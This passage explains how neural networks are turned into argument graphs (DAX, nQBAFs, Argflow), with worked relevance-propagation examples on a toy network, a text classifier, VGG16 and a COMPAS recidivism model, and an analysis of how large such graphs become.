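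Albini and colleagues use the contribution test in a toy example, taking the absolute value of a neuron's activation as its strength. They want a stronger attacker to make its target weaker, and remark that their toy network meets this requirement if it uses tanh. Tanh networks in general do not. In the example here, changing $x_1$ from −1 to −2 makes it a stronger attacker of $h_1$, yet the absolute value of $h_1$'s activation grows from 0.995 to 0.9999. The three published cases avoid this problem because their hidden activations are never negative.

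### A text classifier: words, pooled filters and a topic

The first case is a small convolutional network that takes in 150 words, each represented by an embedding of 300 numbers. Of its 20 filters, ten span three words, five span two and five span four. After max pooling, a final layer turns the 20 results into class probabilities. Albini and colleagues trained this design once on AG-News, to sort news articles into four topics, and once on IMDB, to separate positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy on new texts was 90.1% for AG-News and 81.8% for IMDB.

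They chose three strata: the 150 words, the 20 pooled filters and the predicted class. The contribution test would work between the filters and the class, which are directly connected, but it could not be applied directly between the words and the filters. A word enters the network as 300 numbers, some of them negative, and each has its own weight, so no single weight connects a word to a filter.

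Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) solves this. In its simplest form, it divides a unit's value among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. The shares of a word's 300 numbers add up to a single relevance for the word. A word with positive relevance supports the filter, and one with negative relevance attacks it. Albini and colleagues also chose LRP because they wanted the strength of an argument to equal the strengths of its supporters minus those of its attackers, and shares that add up to a fixed total have this property.

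All 150 words are connected to every filter, but few meet the test for attacking or supporting it. Max pooling passes on only the filter's best match, which contains two, three or four words. If relevance flows back only to that match, as it usually does, at most four words can support or attack the filter.

Sukpanichnant and colleagues also use the sign of relevance, but they calculate relevance differently. Albini and colleagues start again at each filter and divide up that filter's own activation. (Their strength formula adds up correctly only on this reading.) Sukpanichnant and colleagues start once, at the output, and pass the shares down. The two methods disagree in the original example network with $x_1 = 1$ and logistic hidden neurons. There, $h_2$ has an activation of 0.731, and its two inputs contribute −1 and 2. Starting at $h_2$, the share of $x_1$ is −0.731, so $x_1$ attacks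 $h_2$. Starting at the output, $h_2$ first receives a relevance of −1.35 because it counts against the class. The share of $x_1$ is then −1 × −1.35 = 1.35, so Sukpanichnant and colleagues would say that $x_1$ supports $h_2$.

In the first version, support means that $x_1$ raises $h_2$. In the second, it means that $x_1$ helps the class through $h_2$, which it does here by lowering $h_2$. A reader of the first kind of graph has to follow the signs along the path to find out whether an input helped the class. In the second kind, the sign on the lowest edge already accounts for everything above it, so the reader must use that sign alone. The two kinds of graph look alike, so anyone who publishes one should state which kind it is.

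The treatment of biases can also add edges. Sukpanichnant and colleagues divide a neuron's bias equally among its inputs. If a neuron has a bias of 1 and two inputs, an input with the value 0 gets credit for 0.5, so it can become a supporter even though it contributed nothing.

### VGG16: pixels, filters and an object

To test whether the method works on deeper networks, Albini and colleagues applied it to VGG16, which had already been trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, but to avoid overwhelming the user, they again used only three strata: the 224 × 224 pixels, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer and the predicted class.

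Here Albini and colleagues took the test for support from Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient of the class score over each filter's 196 positions. A filter with a positive average supports the class, and one with a negative average gets no edge. They left out attacks in keeping with Grad-CAM, which looks for features that count in favour of a class. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what the network recognised in a photograph, but a filter that counted heavily against the class looks the same as one that made no difference.

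Such filters do occur. Sukpanichnant and colleagues applied their relevance test to the same layer of VGG16 and found attacks as well as supports. In a photograph of a barbell, one filter that responded to the weight plates supported the class "barbell", while another such filter attacked it much more weakly. In a photograph of a baby that the network labelled "diaper", the baby supported the label and the diaper itself attacked it. This surprising result would be useful to someone debugging the classifier if it is true of the network, and a graph without attacks could not have shown it. However, Sukpanichnant and colleagues looked at only three photographs, and they say that more experiments are needed to establish whether it is true.

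The edges from pixels to filters call for even more caution. The method enlarges a filter's 14 × 14 map of responses to the size of the image, multiplies it by the filter's Grad-CAM weight, and counts a pixel as a supporter if the result at its position is positive. An edge therefore means that the filter was active in that part of the image. It doesn't show that the pixel made the filter respond more, because the calculation doesn't trace the pixel's effect through the layers. Each position of the map corresponds to a square of about 16 × 16 pixels, but because of the convolution and pooling below it, the neuron there receives input from an area up to 196 pixels wide, which is most of the image. A pixel far outside the highlighted square may have affected the filter just as much as one inside it.

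### COMPAS: when an input is essential

The third case is a feed-forward network without filters. It predicts whether a person charged with a crime will reoffend within two years, using the COMPAS dataset that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. Albini and colleagues used 12 fields from the records, such as age, sex and number of earlier offences, and divided each into categories. Each category has its own input, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 if not. The resulting 58 inputs feed 8 hidden neurons, which feed the output. With so few units, each whole layer could become a stratum.

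The network's predictions were correct for only 70.2% of people in the test set, even though its listed inputs include two fields, *is_recid* and *is_violent_recid*, that appear to record reoffending itself. Albini and colleagues argue that accuracy didn't matter because they aimed to explain how the network reaches its predictions, whether right or wrong.

Every connection is direct here, so they used the contribution test. The inputs are 0 or 1, and the hidden neurons apply tanh followed by ReLU, which keeps their activations between 0 and 1, so a contribution never has the opposite sign to its weight. In practice, the contribution test differs from the weight test only because inputs and hidden neurons with the value 0 drop out. For any one person, 12 inputs are 1 and the other 46 drop out of the graph.

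This case was meant to try out a third relation, critical support. An ordinary supporter raises its target, but the target might be active without it. Removing a critical supporter would switch the target off. If the hidden neurons of the example network used ReLU, $h_1$ would have a sum of 2 − 1 = 1 and be active. Without $x_1$ the sum would be −1 and the activation 0, so $x_1$ is critical for $h_1$. This is useful information that a strength alone does not give, but the relation can miss inputs that matter jointly. If two inputs each contribute 2 to a neuron, removing either one leaves the neuron active, so neither is critical, even though the neuron depends entirely on the pair.

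The formula that Albini and colleagues give does not quite match this definition. It counts $i$ as a critical supporter of $j$ if

$$a_j > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a_j - w_{ij}a_i \le 0.$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation after tanh, while $w_{ij}a_i$ is a contribution to the sum before tanh. Take a hidden neuron with a sum of 2 and an input that contributes 1. The activation is tanh(2) = 0.964, and 0.964 − 1 is negative, so the formula marks the input as critical. But without this input the sum would still be 1 and the activation 0.762, so the neuron would stay on. Since tanh never reaches 1, the formula marks any input that contributes 1 or more to an active neuron as critical, however much the others contribute. It never misses an input that is critical, because tanh(z) is smaller than z for any positive sum z. Using the sum before tanh in place of $a_j$ would remove the false alarms.

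The mismatch is worse at the output neuron, which uses the logistic function. This function is always above 0, so no hidden neuron can switch the output off. Yet one of the published graphs shows a hidden neuron as a critical supporter of the prediction "Yes". A more sensible test for the output would be whether removing the hidden neuron changes the predicted class.

Removing an input can also describe a person who couldn't exist. Setting the input for "no earlier offences" to 0, and changing nothing else, describes a defendant who fits no category for the number of earlier offences. A real defendant outside that category would belong to another one, whose input would be 1 and might keep the hidden neuron active. Critical support therefore describes the network's arithmetic, and defendants can't use it to learn what would have happened if their record had been different.

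### What a skipped layer hides

Each edge in the COMPAS graph represents one connection, but an edge from a filter to the class in the VGG16 graph represents all the computation in two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each. Twelve convolutional layers lie between the pixels and the chosen filters. The weight and contribution tests don't apply to edges that span several layers, because these edges have no single weight. Relevance and gradients can be computed across any number of layers, but they sum over all the paths between two units.

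Adding up routes can hide a conflict. Suppose that in the original example network the weight from $h_2$ to the output is 2 instead of −2. Then $x_1$ raises the output through $h_1$ (weights 2 and 3) and lowers it through $h_2$ (weights −1 and 2). Both hidden neurons have a sum of 1 and so respond equally to small changes, so we can compare the routes by multiplying their weights, which gives 6 for the first and −2 for the second. A graph without the hidden stratum would show a single edge of support from $x_1$ to the output and omit the negative route. If the weight from $h_2$ were 6, the routes would cancel exactly, and a gradient test would give $x_1$ no edge even though it affects both hidden neurons.

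Albini and colleagues make the same complaint about flat explanations, and it applies to their own graphs wherever these skip layers. Their graphs add only one level to a list of input scores, since all three of their cases have a single hidden stratum, though the method allows more. In *Argflow*, Dejl, He and colleagues (2021) went one level further with VGG16 by including filters from the tenth convolutional layer as well as the last. The graph still omits the nine layers below the tenth and the two between it and the last. They listed recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models, as an open question.

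### Argflow

The four-level graph came from Argflow, a toolkit built by ten people at Imperial College London, including the four who devised DAX. Its Python library extracts the argument graph, and its web portal shows the graph as a diagram or a conversation. Dejl and colleagues presented Argflow at a conference on multi-agent systems in May 2021 and put the code on GitLab.

Argflow's design follows the decisions described above. According to the documentation of *GAFExtractor*, the component that builds the graph, the user supplies a function that draws the influences, one that determines the type of relation, one that gives the strength, and a fourth element that illustrates the arguments. The user can therefore keep the same strata and swap the relevance test for the contribution test to see which edges change. Sukpanichnant and colleagues adapted Argflow's code for their own experiments.

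Argflow is probably no longer maintained. CLArg, the research group behind DAX, doesn't include it on its *Software & Datasets* list, though the list does include a newer tool with Dejl as a contact. This is only indirect evidence, but programs in this field are often abandoned. *Fantastic Argumentation Tools And Where To Find Them* (Persiani, Guerrero and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 59 argumentation programs from three specialist venues and found that only a few had recent updates and only 16 had documentation. The original three cases are also awkward to reproduce, because Albini and colleagues ran them on Python 3.6 and TensorFlow 1.12, a version from 2018. For a small network, it may be quicker to write the tests from scratch, since each takes only a few lines of code.

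## Calculating the strength of each argument by relevance propagation

In the exact translation, an argument's strength is its neuron's activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responded but not how it affected the prediction. $h_1$ and $h_2$ therefore have the same strength, 0.731, although $h_1$ raises the output and $h_2$ lowers it. Sukpanichnant and colleagues use relevance instead, as do Albini and colleagues for their text classifier.

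### The rule, and why it conserves relevance

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In its simplest form, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes this amount to neuron $i$ in the layer below:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lj}}\,R_j$$

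Sukpanichnant and colleagues add the bias $b_j$ and a small positive number $\varepsilon$, called the stabiliser, which is there to keep the denominator away from zero. They divide both equally among the $n$ neurons of the lower layer:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij} + \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{n}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lj} + b_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The output neuron for the class starts with a relevance equal to its activation, and all other output neurons start with zero. The relevance of each neuron below the output layer is the sum of the relevance it receives from the neurons above it, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$.

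This rule neither creates nor loses relevance. If one adds up the numerators for all $n$ lower neurons, the contributions give $\sum_l a_l w_{lj}$ and the $n$ equal shares give $b_j + \varepsilon$. Their total is the denominator, so $j$ passes on exactly $R_j$. Summing over a whole layer then gives

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_j R_j.$$

Repeating the argument down to the inputs shows that the input relevances add up to the output value. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this with Kirchhoff's first law, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

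The example network is easier to follow with a linear output neuron, which returns its weighted sum, 0.731, without applying the logistic function. (Sukpanichnant and colleagues also gave VGG16 a linear output layer.) This change multiplies every relevance by the same factor, so the relevance of $h_2$ goes from −1.35 to −1.462. All biases are 0, and the stabiliser is small enough to ignore.

| Connection | Contribution | Sum at the upper neuron | Relevance of the upper neuron | Relevance passed down |
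|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 \to$ output | 2.193 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 2.193 |
| $h_2 \to$ output | −1.462 | 0.731 | 0.731 | −1.462 |
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | 2 | 1 | 2.193 | 4.386 |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | −1 | 1 | 2.193 | −2.193 |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | −1 | 1 | −1.462 | 1.462 |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | 2 | 1 | −1.462 | −2.924 |

In total, $x_1$ receives 4.386 + 1.462 = 5.848 and $x_2$ receives −2.193 − 2.924 = −5.117. The two add up to 0.731, as they should.

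### Why the scores are so much larger than the output

The relevance of $x_1$ is 8 times the output, and that of $x_2$ is −7 times the output. Similarly, a shop with takings of £8,000 and costs of £7,000 has takings that are 8 times its profit. LRP expresses each contribution as a fraction of the net sum, which is small when large contributions cancel.

The effect multiplies from layer to layer. At the output, the absolute values of the two contributions add up to 3.655, which is 5 times their net sum. At each hidden neuron, this ratio is 3, so the absolute values of the four relevances on the lowest edges add up to 15 times the output. Conservation limits only the signed total, so individual scores can become very large in a deep network with much cancellation.

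Such scores are poor estimates of an input's effect on the output. Setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the output by 1.69, not 5.85, and setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise it by 1.37, not 5.12. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) calls a score qualitatively faithful if its sign matches the feature's true effect, and quantitatively faithful if its size does too. Judged by the effect of setting an input to 0, the scores in the example have the right signs but are more than three times too large.

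### When a neuron's sum is close to zero

Even the signs can be wrong when contributions to a logistic neuron nearly cancel. Suppose $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.51. The contributions to $h_1$ are then 1.02 and −1, which sum to 0.02, so $h_1$ has an activation of 0.505 and a relevance of 1.515. The share of $x_1$ is 1.02/0.02 = 51 times this relevance, or 77.3. If $x_1$ falls further to 0.49, the sum becomes −0.02 and the share of $x_1$ becomes −72.8. So $x_1$ changes from a supporter of $h_1$ to an almost equally strong attacker, although the activation of $h_1$ only falls from 0.505 to 0.495 and the output from −0.12 to −0.15.

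Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the cause in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that LRP gives the same scores as multiplying each input by a modified gradient that replaces the slope of every activation function $f$ with $f(z)/z$, where $z$ is the neuron's summed input. For ReLU this ratio is 1 or 0, and for tanh it never exceeds 1. The logistic function is 0.5 at zero, so the ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. In their experiments, LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with logistic units.

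The ratio also explains the change of sign. A logistic neuron with a negative sum still has a positive activation, so $f(z)/z$ is negative, and LRP labels every input that raises the neuron as an attacker and every input that lowers it as a supporter. Bach and colleagues recommended their rule for tanh and ReLU, which are both 0 at zero. If $h_1$ used ReLU, its activation would be 0.02, its relevance would be 0.06, and the share of $x_1$ would be only 3.06. The filters in the text classifier and in VGG16 use ReLU, so they do not have this problem in the same form.

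Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) nevertheless report in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that small denominators distort the scores, and show unconvincing results for VGG16. Their version of the basic rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, which may explain the difference. A ReLU neuron with bias 1 and contributions of 1.02 and −1 has an activation of 1.02, but this version divides by 0.02. They propose dividing by the number of incoming connections instead, which avoids small denominators but conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

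### What the stabiliser and the bias do to the graph

Bach and colleagues' stabiliser has the same sign as the neuron's sum, so it always moves the denominator away from zero. They did not divide it among the neuron's inputs, so it absorbs some of the relevance. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) derives the lost fraction as $\varepsilon/(|z_j|+\varepsilon)$ for a neuron without a bias. A stabiliser of 0.1 would absorb 9% of the relevance of $h_1$ when its sum is 1, but 83% when its sum is 0.02. This can be an advantage, because the neurons that lose the largest share of their relevance are the ones with the most inflated scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a stabiliser of 0.1 partly for this reason.

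In the rule that Sukpanichnant and colleagues print, $\varepsilon$ is always positive, so if a neuron's sum is slightly negative, the stabiliser moves the denominator towards zero instead of away from it. With a sum of −0.0011 and a stabiliser of 0.001, the denominator is −0.0001, and the scores are about 11 times as large as they would be without the stabiliser. A similar rule in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, by Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), solves this problem by giving $\varepsilon$ the sign of the sum.

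The treatment of the bias matters more, since biases need not be small. According to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), it is one of the main differences between versions of LRP. For example, a neuron might have two inputs that contribute 2 and −1, a bias of 3 and a relevance of 4. Under Bach and colleagues' rule, the inputs receive 2 and −1, and the bias absorbs the remaining 3. If the bias is instead split equally between the inputs, they receive 3.5 and 0.5. The graph would then show the second input as a supporter, even though it lowers the neuron's value.

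Sharing the bias also brings back the problem of small denominators in ReLU networks. Suppose a linear output has a bias of 1 and receives 3 from one ReLU neuron and 0 from an inactive one. The output is 4, and the inactive neuron receives half of the bias, 0.5, as relevance. If its own inputs contribute 0.99 and −1, they sum to −0.01 and receive relevances of −49.5 and 50. The graph would then show two very strong arguments about a neuron that had no effect on the output. The original rule would give the inactive neuron no relevance to pass on.

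Exact conservation therefore has a drawback, and it is doubtful that the benefit outweighs it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues offered both options and let the biases absorb relevance by default. A third option in an argument graph is to make each bias its own argument, as Giordano's translation allows. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues already describe the bias as an extra neuron with nothing below it, in which relevance gets trapped. A bias argument would need a base score equal to its relevance, because it has no supporters or attackers to account for its strength.

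### One argument per connection

A neural QBAF (nQBAF) turns these numbers into a graph. For every connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ there is an argument $\alpha_{ij}$, and the output has one argument of its own. All arguments that stand for the same neuron form a group. An argument supports or attacks the group of the neuron at the upper end of its connection, according to the sign of its relevance. Sukpanichnant and colleagues define the strengths as follows:

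- The output argument's strength is the output's activation.
- The strength of $\alpha_{ij}$ is $R_{i\leftarrow j}$, with its sign.
- The strength of a group is the sum of the strengths of its members, which is the neuron's relevance $R_i$.
- Every base score is 0.

The example network has seven arguments. The group for $x_1$ contains one argument about $h_1$, with strength 4.386, and one about $h_2$, with strength 1.462, so the group's strength is 5.848. Each hidden neuron has only one outgoing connection, so its group contains one argument. The group for $h_2$ has a strength of −1.462, which means $h_2$ counts against the class, not that it is inactive. All base scores are 0, so they carry no information about the network, whereas in the exact translation they encode the biases.

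The two arguments for $x_1$ are clearly meant to have one target each, because the strength formula applies only to arguments with exactly one target and the published diagram shows one for each. Taken literally, however, the definition of the edges depends only on which neuron an argument stands for, so both arguments would have edges to both hidden neurons.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) make it easier to see what such a strength measures. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, they assign relevance to whole paths through the network and scale it so that all paths together add up to 1. The example has four paths:

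| Path | Scaled relevance |
|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1 \to$ output | 6 |
| $x_2 \to h_1 \to$ output | −3 |
| $x_1 \to h_2 \to$ output | 2 |
| $x_2 \to h_2 \to$ output | −4 |

The relevance of a neuron is the sum over the paths that run through it, so $h_1$ has 6 − 3 = 3. Likewise, the strength of an nQBAF argument is the sum over the paths that use its connection. Each argument from an input stands for a single path if the network has one hidden layer, but for many if it has more. Paths with opposite signs can then cancel within one argument, so an nQBAF of a deep network can hide conflicts even if it includes every neuron.

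### Strengths in a deep argumentative explanation

Albini and colleagues keep strengths positive and let the type of edge carry the sign. For their text classifier, with output $o$, filter $j$ and word $i$, the strengths are

$$\sigma(o) = a_o, \qquad \sigma(j) = |R(o,j)|, \qquad \sigma(i,j) = \left|R(j,i)\cdot\frac{R(o,j)}{a_j}\right|.$$

$R(o,j)$ is the relevance that filter $j$ receives from the output. $R(j,i)$ is the relevance that $i$ receives when the calculation restarts at $j$ and distributes the activation of $j$. The fraction rescales these values so that they add up to the relevance of $j$ instead of its activation.

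In the example, dividing the activation of $h_1$ between the inputs gives 1.462 to $x_1$ and −0.731 to $x_2$. The scaling factor is 2.193/0.731 = 3, so the strengths are 4.386 and 2.193. For $h_2$, the shares are −0.731 and 1.462 and the factor is −2, so the strengths are 1.462 and 2.924. All four strengths are the absolute values of the corresponding nQBAF strengths.

Albini and colleagues require these strengths to satisfy additive monotonicity, which means that every argument's strength equals the strengths of its supporters minus those of its attackers. The example passes this test at every level:

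- Output: 2.193 − 1.462 = 0.731
- $h_1$: 4.386 − 2.193 = 2.193
- $h_2$: 2.924 − 1.462 = 1.462

They also require dialectical monotonicity, which means that stronger attackers make an argument weaker and stronger supporters make it stronger, other things being equal. This follows from additive monotonicity, under which an argument's strength is the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers.

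For supporters minus attackers to equal the activation of $j$, the activation must be positive and the shares must add up to all of it. If the activation were negative, the difference would have the right size but the wrong sign. ReLU filters meet the first condition because their activations are never negative, and a filter with an activation of 0 drops out of the graph. When there are biases, the shares add up to the full activation only if the rule distributes the biases among them or leaves the biases out of the denominator. Albini and colleagues say they ignore biases in their formulas for simplicity.

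Albini and colleagues' other two cases use different strengths. For the COMPAS network, a hidden neuron's strength is $|w_{jo}a_j|$ and an input's is $|w_{ij}w_{jo}a_i|$. On the example network, $h_1$ would again have a strength of 2.193, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have 6 and 3. The difference, 6 − 3, does not equal 2.193 because the input strengths measure contributions before the activation function and the hidden strengths measure them after it. Here they required only that subtracting a critical supporter's strength from its target's strength leaves zero or less, rather than additive monotonicity.

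For VGG16, a pixel's strength is its value in a filter's enlarged and weighted Grad-CAM map. The filter's strength is the sum over its pixels, and the class's strength is the sum over the filters. Additive monotonicity holds by definition if the sum over filters leaves out those with negative weights, which have no edge in the graph. But the class's strength may not equal the score the network computed for it.

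### The same edge, with opposite signs

Here is the example network under all three methods, with the strength of the argument at the lower end of each edge.

| Edge | Exact translation | DAX | nQBAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 \to$ output | support, 0.731 | support, 2.193 | support, 2.193 |
| $h_2 \to$ output | attack, 0.731 | attack, 1.462 | attack, −1.462 |
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | support, 1 | support, 4.386 | support, 4.386 |
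| $x_2 \to h_1$ | attack, 0.5 | attack, 2.193 | attack, −2.193 |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | attack, 1 | attack, 1.462 | support, 1.462 |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | support, 0.5 | support, 2.924 | attack, −2.924 |

The methods label the last two edges differently because the exact translation and DAX label an input by its effect on $h_2$, while the nQBAF labels it by its effect on the class.

The nQBAF's use of "support" is hard to reconcile with the word's ordinary meaning. In a debate, supporting a claim makes it more credible, but $x_1$ makes $h_2$ less active. The label makes sense only if the argument for $h_2$ is "what $h_2$ did was good for the class" rather than "this pattern is present". Under that interpretation, $h_2$ has a strength of −1.462, and $x_1$ brings it closer to zero. A user who has just seen a picture of the pattern that activates $h_2$ will probably assume the argument is that the pattern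 is present, so the DAX labels are safer for explanations that illustrate their hidden units.

The signs and strengths have to come from the same method. With DAX labels and nQBAF strengths, $h_2$ would have a supporter of strength −2.924 and an attacker of strength 1.462, so neither label would match the sign of its strength.

### Twelve properties

Sukpanichnant and colleagues adapted twelve properties from earlier work on argument graphs and proved that every nQBAF has all of them. They take this as a sign that nQBAFs "may align with human reasoning". Most of the properties, however, can be proved from conservation in a line or two.

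The first property, additive monotonicity, requires a group's strength to equal the sum of its attackers' and supporters' strengths. Because nQBAF strengths have signs, they can be added directly, as in 1.462 − 2.924 = −1.462 for $h_2$. This is conservation expressed in terms of arguments. Inputs have nothing below them, so Sukpanichnant and colleagues add imaginary arguments there, each with the same strength as its corresponding input argument, which makes the property hold by construction at the input level.

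Five more concern a single group:

- *Balance*: a group with no attackers or supporters has a strength equal to its total base score, which is 0.
- *Weakening* and *strengthening*: a group with only attackers has a strength below 0, and a group with only supporters has a strength above 0.
- *Weakening soundness* and *strengthening soundness*: a group with a strength below 0 has at least one attacker, and a group with a strength above 0 has at least one supporter.

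By definition, attackers have negative strengths and supporters have positive ones, so these five follow from the rules of addition. Negative numbers add up to a negative number, and a sum can be negative only if at least one of its terms is.

Base score reinforcement requires that, if two groups have the same attackers and supporters, the one with the higher total base score is stronger. Since all base scores are 0, no group has a higher total than another, so the property holds vacuously, as stated in the proof.

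The other five also compare two groups. Equivalence requires the groups to have equal strengths if their attackers, supporters and base scores are the same. Attack counting and support counting apply when one group has all of the other's attackers or supporters and more. Attack reinforcement and support reinforcement apply when one group's attackers or supporters have a greater total strength. All five require the two groups to have the same attackers, the same supporters or both. But every argument in an nQBAF has only one target, so two different groups can never share an attacker or a supporter, and can meet this requirement only if neither has any attackers or neither has any supporters.

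These properties therefore apply to very few pairs of groups, and to none in the example network, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have one attacker and one supporter of their own. A better version would compare the strengths of the attackers and supporters instead of their identities, as Albini and colleagues do in their definition of dialectical monotonicity. The five properties would then apply to many pairs and still follow from conservation.

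The proofs rely only on relevance being conserved and the labels matching the signs, not on the weights. Suppose a rule ignores the weights and divides each neuron's relevance equally among the neurons below it. In the example, $h_1$, $h_2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would each receive 0.366. All four would be labelled as supporting the class, even though $h_2$ and $x_2$ lower the output. The resulting graph would still have all twelve properties, and any other network with the same layout and output would get an identical graph.

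When they introduced LRP, Bach and colleagues similarly warned that conserving relevance is not enough to guarantee a meaningful explanation. They constructed a rule that distributes relevance according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. The rule conserves relevance, but it gives every input the same sign as the prediction. Sarpong and Commey list conservation among the choices that define an attribution method, so it can't also be evidence that the method is right.

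The twelve properties are still useful for catching mistakes such as mixed sign conventions. But experiments are needed to test whether relevance reflects what a network does, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that several propagation methods, including LRP, produced explanations that did not depend on the parameters of the network's later layers.

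## Counting the arguments: how large the graph becomes

The size of an argument graph depends on the network and on which parts of it become arguments. Potyka's exact translation has one argument for every neuron, the nQBAFs of Sukpanichnant and colleagues have one for every connection, and the trees of Albini and colleagues have one for every route from a unit to the output.

### Three ways to count

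Take a fully connected network with $n_0$ inputs, hidden layers of $n_1, \dots, n_d$ neurons and a single output. The numbers of arguments are

$$\text{per neuron:}\quad 1 + n_d + n_{d-1} + \dots + n_0$$

$$\text{per connection:}\quad 1 + n_d + n_d n_{d-1} + \dots + n_1 n_0$$

$$\text{per route:}\quad 1 + n_d + n_d n_{d-1} + \dots + n_d n_{d-1} \cdots n_0$$

The 1 at the start of each sum is the argument for the output.

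| Layers, inputs first | Per neuron | Per connection | Per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 (the example network) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 31 | 211 | 1,111 |
| 8, 32, 16, 8, 1 | 65 | 905 | 37,001 |
| 54, then five layers of 500, then 1 | 2,555 | 1,027,501 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row describes the largest network in Ayoobi and colleagues' experiments, with only one of its seven output classes kept. The network predicts the type of forest on a piece of land and is tiny by current standards.

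With a single hidden layer, an input has exactly one route through each hidden neuron, so the second and third counts are equal. With more layers, they differ. If every layer has $n$ units, an extra layer adds $n$ arguments to the first graph and $n^2$ to the second, but multiplies the size of the third by about $n$.

In the second row, 210 of the 211 arguments stand for connections. Sukpanichnant and colleagues' algorithm also creates an imaginary argument below each of the 100 input connections, for a total of 311. Their grouping reduces the number of edges but leaves the number of arguments unchanged. Each hidden neuron in the lower layer has ten arguments, one for each of its outgoing connections. Without groups, every argument from an input would need an edge to each of the ten, and the graph would have 1,110 edges. With groups, it needs one edge to the whole group, and the graph has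 210 edges.

### The published cases

The formulas give upper limits for DAXs, because a unit whose influence fails the test for attack or support gets no argument.

| Network | Units in the three strata | Most arguments possible | Arguments for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 171 | 81 | 73 |
| VGG16 | 50,689 | 25,690,625 | 1,472,224 |
| COMPAS | 67 | 473 | at most 105 |

For the text classifier, the route formula alone would allow 1 + 20 + 20 × 150 = 3,021 arguments. But max pooling limits each of the 20 filters to one window of two to four words, so there can be at most 10 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 60 word arguments, or 81 arguments including the filters and the class. The published graph, for a business news story, has 73. Two inactive three-word filters would explain the difference of eight, because each would remove four arguments (the filter and its three words), but other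 combinations are possible.

In VGG16, each of the 50,176 pixels can appear as a separate argument for each of the 512 filters, which gives a maximum of almost 25.7 million arguments. The graph for a photograph of an electric guitar had 1,472,224, under 6% of the maximum, because it leaves out most pixel-filter pairs.

Even so, most of these arguments repeat one another. Each filter's map has only 196 values before the method enlarges it, so the strengths of all 25.7 million possible arguments come from 512 × 196 = 100,352 numbers. Using 196 square patches instead of pixels as the input stratum would lower the limit to 100,865 arguments and lose very little information, but that is still far too many to read. Adding the 512 filters of the tenth convolutional layer as another stratum, as Argflow does, would raise the limit for a tree with pixels to about 13 billion.

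The COMPAS tree can have 473 arguments: 58 × 8 copies of inputs, 8 hidden neurons and one output. If we count only the 12 inputs that are 1 for a given person, 12 × 8 + 8 + 1 = 105 arguments remain. Leaving out an inactive hidden neuron and its 12 input copies removes 13 more. If three of the eight hidden neurons were inactive, 66 arguments would remain.

### The whole of VGG16

These VGG16 figures cover only three strata. A full nQBAF would need an argument for every connection between neurons. Each neuron in the second convolutional layer receives input from 3 × 3 positions in 64 filters, so it has 576 incoming connections. The layer has 224 × 224 × 64 neurons, or about 3.2 million, so this layer alone has 1.85 billion connections.

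Repeating the calculation for all 13 convolutional layers and the three fully connected ones gives about 15.5 billion connections, ignoring pooling and the slightly lower number of connections at the image's edges. At one argument per second, reading them would take 490 years. The exact translation would need about 13.7 million arguments, again ignoring pooling. A tree with one argument per route would need roughly 10⁵³.

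VGG16 stores far fewer weights than this, about 138 million, because a filter reuses its weights at every position. An nQBAF can't reuse its arguments this way, because the relevance passed along a connection depends on the activations at that position. Two connections with the same weight can therefore have different strengths, or even opposite signs.

### Why a graph becomes unreadable

A graph can be hard to read because it has too many nodes, but also because of its density, the number of edges per node. The whole COMPAS network, drawn neuron by neuron, has only 67 nodes but 472 edges, about seven per node. The edges between the inputs and the hidden neurons would cross so often that few readers could follow any one of them.

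A pair of drawings by Ayoobi and colleagues shows how much density can matter. They trained their own COMPAS network with 52 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, and merged the hidden neurons into 16 clusters for one drawing and 3 for the other. They call the first clearly hard to interpret and the second more comprehensible. Counting inputs, clusters and the output, the first has 69 nodes and the second 56, which is not a great difference. The number of possible edges, however, falls from 848 to 159. (Both drawings also leave out edges with low weights.)

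Copies of the same input also make its overall effect harder to see. For one person in Albini and colleagues' COMPAS data, a drawing with one node per neuron has up to 21 nodes and 104 edges. The tree has the same number of edges but up to 105 nodes. Its edges need not cross, so each is easy to follow. But to see how the person's age affected the prediction, a reader has to find up to eight copies of the same input and combine their effects.

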